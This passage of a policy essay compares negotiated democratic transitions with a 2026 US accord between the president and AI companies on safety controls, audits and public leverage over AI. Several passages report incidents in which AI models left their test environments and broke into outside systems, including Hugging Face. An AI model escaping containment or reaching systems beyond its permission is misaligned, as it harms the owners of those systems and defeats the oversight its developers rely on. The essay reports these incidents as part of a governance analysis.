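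The hardest problem is that a strong opposition can cause both a pact and a lasting democracy. Rulers negotiate with opponents who can paralyse the country, and those opponents can later defend the new constitution. The invented figures below describe 100 new democracies in which a pact has no effect on survival. Whether or not there was a pact, 80 per cent survive if the opposition was strong and 40 per cent if it was weak.

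| | New democracies | Survive |
|---|---|---|
| Strong opposition, pact | 40 | 32 |
| Strong opposition, no pact | 10 | 8 |
| Weak opposition, pact | 10 | 4 |
| Weak opposition, no pact | 40 | 16 |

A researcher who cannot observe the opposition's strength will find that democracy survived in 36 of the 50 countries with a pact (72 per cent) and 24 of the 50 without one (48 per cent). The pact will seem to raise the survival rate by 24 percentage points even though it had no effect. Guo and Stradiotto's result is open to this objection. So is Kadivar's, because only a well-organized opposition can keep an unarmed campaign going for years. The studies of trials and amnesties had the same problem.

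Researchers could address this problem by comparing countries whose oppositions were equally strong, but nobody has a good measure of opposition strength in a dictatorship. Votes are a poor guide when elections are unfree. The 2022 study used the age of the oldest opposition party at the talks, but an old party may have few members. The study acknowledges that strong organizations might explain both the pacts and what followed, in which case skilful negotiation deserves less credit than it usually gets.

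Many of the studies also measure outcomes too early. The 2022 study scores each attempt by how much democracy had increased three years later, which can be too soon to tell whether it succeeded or failed. It lists Taiwan in 1990 among the failures, but Taiwan elected an entirely new legislature in 1992 and chose its president by popular vote in 1996. It counts Mali in 1991 as a successful pact, but Mali's army overthrew the elected government in 2012.

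The 2022 study uses Tunisia to illustrate how a union makes a pact work. The dictator Zine El Abidine Ben Ali fled in January 2011 after four weeks of protest. That October, the Islamist party Ennahda won the most seats in an assembly elected to write a constitution. In 2013 gunmen killed two left-wing politicians, opposition deputies walked out, and crowds demanded that the government resign.

The Tunisian General Labour Union (UGTT), founded in 1946 and with hundreds of thousands of members, then brought the parties together. With the employers' federation, the human rights league and the bar association, it drew up a road map and pressed every side to sign. Ennahda handed the government to a cabinet of non-party experts, and in January 2014 the assembly approved a constitution by 200 votes out of 216. The four organizations won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2015. A researcher judging the pact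 three years after it was signed would reasonably have counted it a success.

On 25 July 2021 Tunisia's president, Kais Saied, elected in 2019, dismissed the prime minister and suspended parliament. Many Tunisians celebrated, because the economy had stagnated and the parties were unpopular. Saied then ruled by decree, and in 2022 he replaced the constitution through a referendum with a turnout of only about 30 per cent. He won a second term in 2024 after the authorities jailed or disqualified most of his serious rivals.

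A defender of pacts could say that the 2013 agreement settled the conflict between Islamists and their opponents, as intended, and was never meant to deliver growth. The case could also support Kadivar's theory, because the uprising that removed Ben Ali was short. But both accounts rely on durable organizations like the UGTT, which did not stop Saied.

Saied's task was easier because part of the settlement was unfinished. The 2014 constitution provided for a constitutional court to rule on a president's emergency powers, but parliament had to elect some of the judges by a two-thirds majority, and in seven years the parties never agreed on them. When Saied invoked those powers, no court was in place to rule that he had exceeded them.

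## Who is setting the terms of the AI transition, and whether publics can gain a place

Scholars studied pacts and protests to explain how dictatorships end, so anything their findings suggest about artificial intelligence rests on analogy. The comparison is still useful because a few leaders are again writing rules for a change that will affect everyone, and nobody knows how much power each side will have afterwards. President Donald Trump drew a similar parallel in September 2026. The Jerusalem Post reported in *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* that he described a new agreement with AI companies as "almost like a constitution".

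### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his administration's new name for AI). The executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, and Elon Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX. The one-page accord calls for companies with the most capable ("frontier") models to set up four layers of control. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the layers, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that the companies and the government agreed on in December.

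| Commitment | Date |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including cyber, biological and chemical risks | Roadmap by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work | 31 December 2026 |
| An independent external auditor | Hired by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing the work |
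| An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes problems | The companies "aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

The first commitment also covers models that break into outside systems. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

Zuckerberg reportedly wrote the first draft of the Accord. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to a state dinner the week before. According to *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Zuckerberg had sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson, and Huang and administration officials later helped shape the text or gather support. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the executives agreed the Accord, but their companies did not sign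 it. No union, consumer group, smaller developer or foreign government signed it either.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for safety. If they do, they will be writing the standards they have to follow. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump suggested about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". In October he announced a government task force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Andrew Ferguson, would lead it.

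### How far the Accord is a pact

Like any pact, the Accord was made by a limited group of leaders and sets rules, though very general ones. Guarantees of each side's vital interests are harder to find in it. Spain's 1977 economic agreement provides an example of such guarantees.

| | Moncloa Pacts, 1977 | White House Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who signed | Ten politicians from the government and the opposition | The president and six company executives |
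| Who did not | Unions and employers | Microsoft, Amazon, opposition politicians, unions and everyone else |
| What each side gave | Wage restraint in return for tax, social and political reforms | Safety controls from the companies, nothing in writing from the government |
| Penalties | Loss of tax and credit benefits for companies that broke the wage limit | None |

The companies may still have received something in return. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump continues to oppose federal legislation on AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that he also backed the rapid building of data centres despite local concerns. This may amount to an exchange in which the companies promise restraint and the government leaves them alone. But that is an inference,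 and the pact's text partly contradicts it by saying that it may make sense to "codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. The companies' freedom from regulation is therefore poorly guaranteed, because it depends on the current president's views.

Supporters and critics disagree about whether a voluntary agreement is enough. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls such self-regulation a positive step in many ways but says it leaves questions open. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the agreement only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center replied that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers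 would reduce the harm.

Companies' record on earlier promises gives some reason for doubt. Researchers scored 16 companies on eight commitments the companies had made to the White House in 2023, and the average score was 54 per cent. On protecting the files that contain a trained model, 11 of the 16 scored zero. The scores are based on what companies disclosed, so some may have kept promises without the public being able to know.

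Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it could acquire some legal force indirectly. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, which might include a company that announces a safety control and does not operate it. The FTC confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, and it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Its chairman helps oversee the voluntary Accord while his agency investigates two of the signatories. This could strengthen the Accord by giving the companies a reason to show good faith, but it could also let the government drop an investigation in return for cooperation on something else. Private lawsuits could also give the Accord some legal force, and OpenAI already faces a class action over a break-in by its models at the AI company Hugging Face.

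### Other bargains

The Accord is at least public, unlike the framework for reviewing AI models before their release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) describes a June 2026 order that encourages developers to give the government and some critical infrastructure operators 30 days of access to a model before its release. Earlier drafts had said 90. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials and the largest companies agreed in August on a voluntary framework for such reviews and kept it private, which annoyed smaller developers. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish it. The lasting grievance over Poland's private talks at Magdalenka suggests one cost of such secrecy.

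In Britain, talks began after King Charles III invited AI developers and others to Dumfries House in Scotland. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were among the companies that agreed to ten principles two months later. Ditchley, a private foundation, drafted the framework.

The US and Chinese governments are also bargaining with each other. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. When Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included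 that promise, so outsiders can't tell exactly what either side accepted.

### What the public can bring to bear

Americans are wary of AI and want rules for it. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Pew Research Center, 2025) found that 50 per cent of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. Both surveys predate the incidents of 2026, so opinion may have hardened since. They don't measure how much people would give up for such rules or whether they would vote on the issue.

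Voting is the public's most obvious source of power, but it has so far produced little federal law on frontier models. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw AI far beyond human ability and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development, and create a federal department for AI. The magazine *Reason* objected that the bill would criminalize some of today's AI. After the midterm elections in November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. Trump could veto either version, and an override would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes.

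A midterm election is also an imprecise way to express a view on AI, since the same ballot covers prices, immigration and much else. Campaign money makes it even less precise. Brockman, who signed the Accord for OpenAI, was an early funder of Leading the Future, a political fund that started in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. Voters who want stricter rules may therefore have to rely on one AI company's money to offset another's.

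The states have done more. Duball describes laws on chatbots and automated decisions about people, and California has required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026), OpenAI proposed basing federal rules partly on such laws. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the proposal came while Washington was looking for a federal approach and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, was meeting congressional leaders. Like Zuckerberg, OpenAI gained influence by having a draft ready.

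Local governments can refuse the companies the land they need for data centres. Data Center Watch, which tracks opposition to data centres, counted $18 billion of American projects that opponents blocked and $46 billion that they delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against a large project after residents objected to its use of water and power. The developer kept the site, which lay outside the city, and redesigned the cooling to use less water.

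Tucson residents' refusal changed what the company built, but not how it would train or test its models, which the council was not deciding. A town that wins lower electricity bills has little reason to hold out for safety rules that would benefit everyone else. Opponents would need to coordinate across many towns to use permits as leverage over national terms, much as Solidarity turned separate strikes into one negotiation.

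Employees of AI companies have more direct leverage. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against a military contract, and Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. It removed that promise in February 2025. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed Altman, and he was back within five days. The threat worked, but it weakened a board that was meant to restrain the company, and employees with valuable shares may not want what the public wants.

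Writers and actors have shown that workers elsewhere can win terms on AI too. About 11,500 American film and television writers stopped work for 148 days in 2023. Under the contract that ended the strike, studios may not require writers to use AI and must tell them when material they are given was written by AI. These terms cover one industry and expire with the contract, but they are more specific than anything in the Accord, and the union can enforce them.

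Marches are easier to organize but have less immediate effect. Protesters marched over AI in London on 21 November 2026, and *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports the launch of Team Human, a movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down. The statistical link between mass protest and democratic transitions had faded by about 2014, which is a reason for caution, though protest inside a democracy may work differently because politicians fear losing votes. Chile's 2019 protests suggest that a movement can force a decision without controlling its content. A campaign that unites people worried about jobs, electricity bills and human survival would probably divide once legislators asked which rules to write.

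### If automation weakens the strike

Trade unions took part in the most successful negotiated transitions, and strikes often pushed rulers to negotiate. AI may weaken the threat of strikes. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue more generally that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI can supply these more cheaply, companies and states will have less reason to respond to human wishes, even if no AI ever rebels and no one intends the result. Formal rights may survive but count for less. It could also be hard for one country to stop this alone, because if it kept people in their jobs, it might lose ground to competitors that did not.

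Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine reach a similar conclusion in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) by comparing AI to oil. Governments that live on oil income often neglect schools and civil liberties because they don't need a productive population to pay taxes. A government or company that gets most of its income from AI might neglect people in the same way. Drago and Laine recommend making AI safer without concentrating control of it, spreading tools that make individuals more productive, and strengthening democratic institutions before the AI income arrives.

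The argument also applies to soldiers. Romania's uprising succeeded when troops changed sides, and the Argentine government struggled in 1987 because few units would move against the rebels. A ruler with automated police and weapons would not face the risk of troops refusing orders. This is an inference from the older cases, but it may be more worrying than the point about workers, because an army's refusal to shoot has protected many movements that could not stop the economy.

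How much leverage strikers lose to automation depends on which tasks still need workers. Suppose 1,000 dockworkers handle all the containers in a port that earns 100 a day, and automation cuts their number to 100. If the remaining workers handle a tenth of the containers and machines move the rest, a strike costs the port 10 a day. If every container still needs those workers at some stage, a strike costs 100 a day, as before. The cost falls to zero only when machines can do every essential stage.

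American ports look more like the second case. Shipping containers had eliminated most dock work decades earlier, yet when about 45,000 dockworkers struck in October 2024, they closed ports from Maine to Texas. Within three days employers offered a pay rise of about 62 per cent over six years, and the final contract kept a ban on fully automated terminals. But even essential workers can lose a strike if their employer can find replacements. President Ronald Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers in 1981 and kept planes flying with supervisors and military staff. AI that can replace strikers at short notice would let many more employers do the same.

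Another reply is that there is plenty of time. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that organizations take decades to absorb a major technology, and that many people will work at directing and checking AI systems. If they are right, unions will keep much of their leverage for years and can use it to negotiate the next stage. However, bargaining power may fall long before jobs disappear, because a company can weaken it just by convincing its staff that it could replace them.

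The comparison with oil is also open to question. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo examined more than a century of data on countries and reported in 2011 that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one. In Venezuela, oil income helped pay for four decades of elected government, though the parties that shared it became complacent. These cases support Drago and Laine's advice about institutions more than their fear that the income itself will ruin them.

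The example of pensioners is also somewhat reassuring, because it shows that people can keep political influence after their labour is no longer needed. Pensioners cannot strike and few could riot effectively, but democracies spend a large share of their budgets on them because they vote. However, today's pensioners live among workers who pay taxes and expect to retire themselves, so their example does not show that a whole population could keep its influence if everyone's labour became unnecessary at once.

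### Proposals for a place at the table

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, propose a global citizens' assembly on AI. Members of a citizens' assembly are chosen by lottery, usually adjusted to match the population by age, sex, region and education. They hear from experts and interested groups, discuss the question in small groups with trained moderators, and vote on recommendations. They do not have to please a party or donors, or run for election.

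Such assemblies have influenced national decisions where politicians had arranged in advance to respond. In 2017, Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalizing abortion. Parliament called a referendum, and 66 per cent of voters agreed the next year. In France, 150 citizens produced 149 proposals on climate policy by 2020. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but the government dropped or weakened many. Taiwan tried the method on AI in 2024, while Tang was a minister. About 450 randomly chosen people discussed fraudulent online advertisements that used fake images of celebrities. Parliament passed a law that year making platforms responsible for removing such advertisements.

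A global assembly would have no parliament to act on its advice. It would also give little weight to the countries with the most control over AI. If 100 members matched the world's population, about 4 would be American, 17 Chinese and 18 Indian. The US government is unlikely to accept direction from such a body, and the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) records its "rejection of global governance" for AI. An assembly could still matter by showing what informed people from many countries agree on, which ordinary polls do not. But the history of pacts suggests that negotiators listen to people who can withhold something, and an assembly on its own can withhold nothing. To have influence, it would need unions, parties or governments to adopt its recommendations as their demands.

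Other proposals would place representatives inside the companies. German law already gives employees half of the seats on the supervisory boards of companies with more than 2,000 workers, though the chair, whom shareholders normally control, can break a tie. A similar rule could put employees or members of the public on the board committees that the Accord requires, where they would see audit results as they arrived instead of waiting for a leak. Companies have experimented with weaker forms of participation. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and trained one experimental model on the result. Anthropic chose the question and decided what to do with the answer.

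Critics sometimes underrate the case for leaving the terms to governments and experts. Some of the evidence is secret, such as intelligence on what hostile states can do, and some would help attackers if published. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that the federal government has abilities "that no private company can replicate", including access to classified intelligence and expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear defence. Officials can also act within days, while an assembly takes months. And voters can remove an elected government if they dislike what it does, but not a randomly chosen panel.

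The same OpenAI document says that the main choices belong to "democratic processes", and the two positions are compatible. Experts can judge whether a control works, but they have no special authority on how much risk is worth taking for faster medical progress, or on who should receive the profits. Much of the expertise now belongs to the companies, though, so a government that relies on experts may end up relying on the firms it is supposed to supervise.

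All of these proposals seem to assume a single moment of decision, and there may not be one. In the United States alone, June to December 2026 brought an executive order, a private framework, a public accord, a task force and a set of deadlines. If AI spreads as gradually as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, people will settle its terms through thousands of contracts, court cases, permits and product decisions. A single assembly or summit would then matter less than a lasting right to intervene.

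Hungary's dissenters had such a right in 1989 and used it to force a referendum on one clause of the pact. Americans have no national referendum, but Californians can propose laws with about 547,000 signatures, and five of the six companies that signed the Accord are headquartered there. Congress could override such a law, as some members have tried to do with state rules on AI.

### Where the analogy fails

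AI companies are gaining power, unlike the generals who were giving it up in the 1980s. Outgoing rulers wanted protection from what a democracy might do later. AI companies face little such danger today, but the public may need protection from what the companies can do later. This reverses the commitment problem, because the promises now come from the companies, which expect to grow stronger. If the older logic holds, the public should prefer terms that a company cannot withdraw when its position improves, such as laws and auditors with their own legal powers. The best time to obtain them would be while companies still need permits, staff and public trust.

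Most of the countries where the leading AI companies operate already hold elections, and a future Congress and president could replace the Accord with an ordinary statute. Trump also had an electoral mandate when he signed it, unlike Poland's Communists in 1989. The public therefore has less trouble winning the vote than making it affect decisions inside private companies. The transitions literature is more useful on the first problem than on the second. Its closest parallel may be Chile's reserved domains, which kept military budgets beyond the reach of elected governments, but Chile's constitution protected those domains, and AI companies have no such constitutional protection.

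Rivalry between states also has no close equivalent in the earlier cases. A Spanish wage agreement did not depend on whether Portugal signed one, but an American limit on frontier AI would shrink American companies' lead if China did not adopt a similar one. Both the companies and the government can use this as an argument against concessions at home. The argument has some force, but it is also convenient for those who make it. The public has no seat in the talks with China that might remove it, and neither do other countries, including Britain and India, whose people will live with the consequences.

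Finally, technology keeps changing what the parties are bargaining over. Spain's negotiators understood the monarchy, strikes and provinces they were discussing, and none of these gained new powers during the talks. The June 2026 order focused on the 30 days before a model's release. By September, Mascellino reports, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models left their test environments and entered other people's systems, and the Accord's requests included controls during training as well. Early access to a finished model would have done little about an accident during testing.
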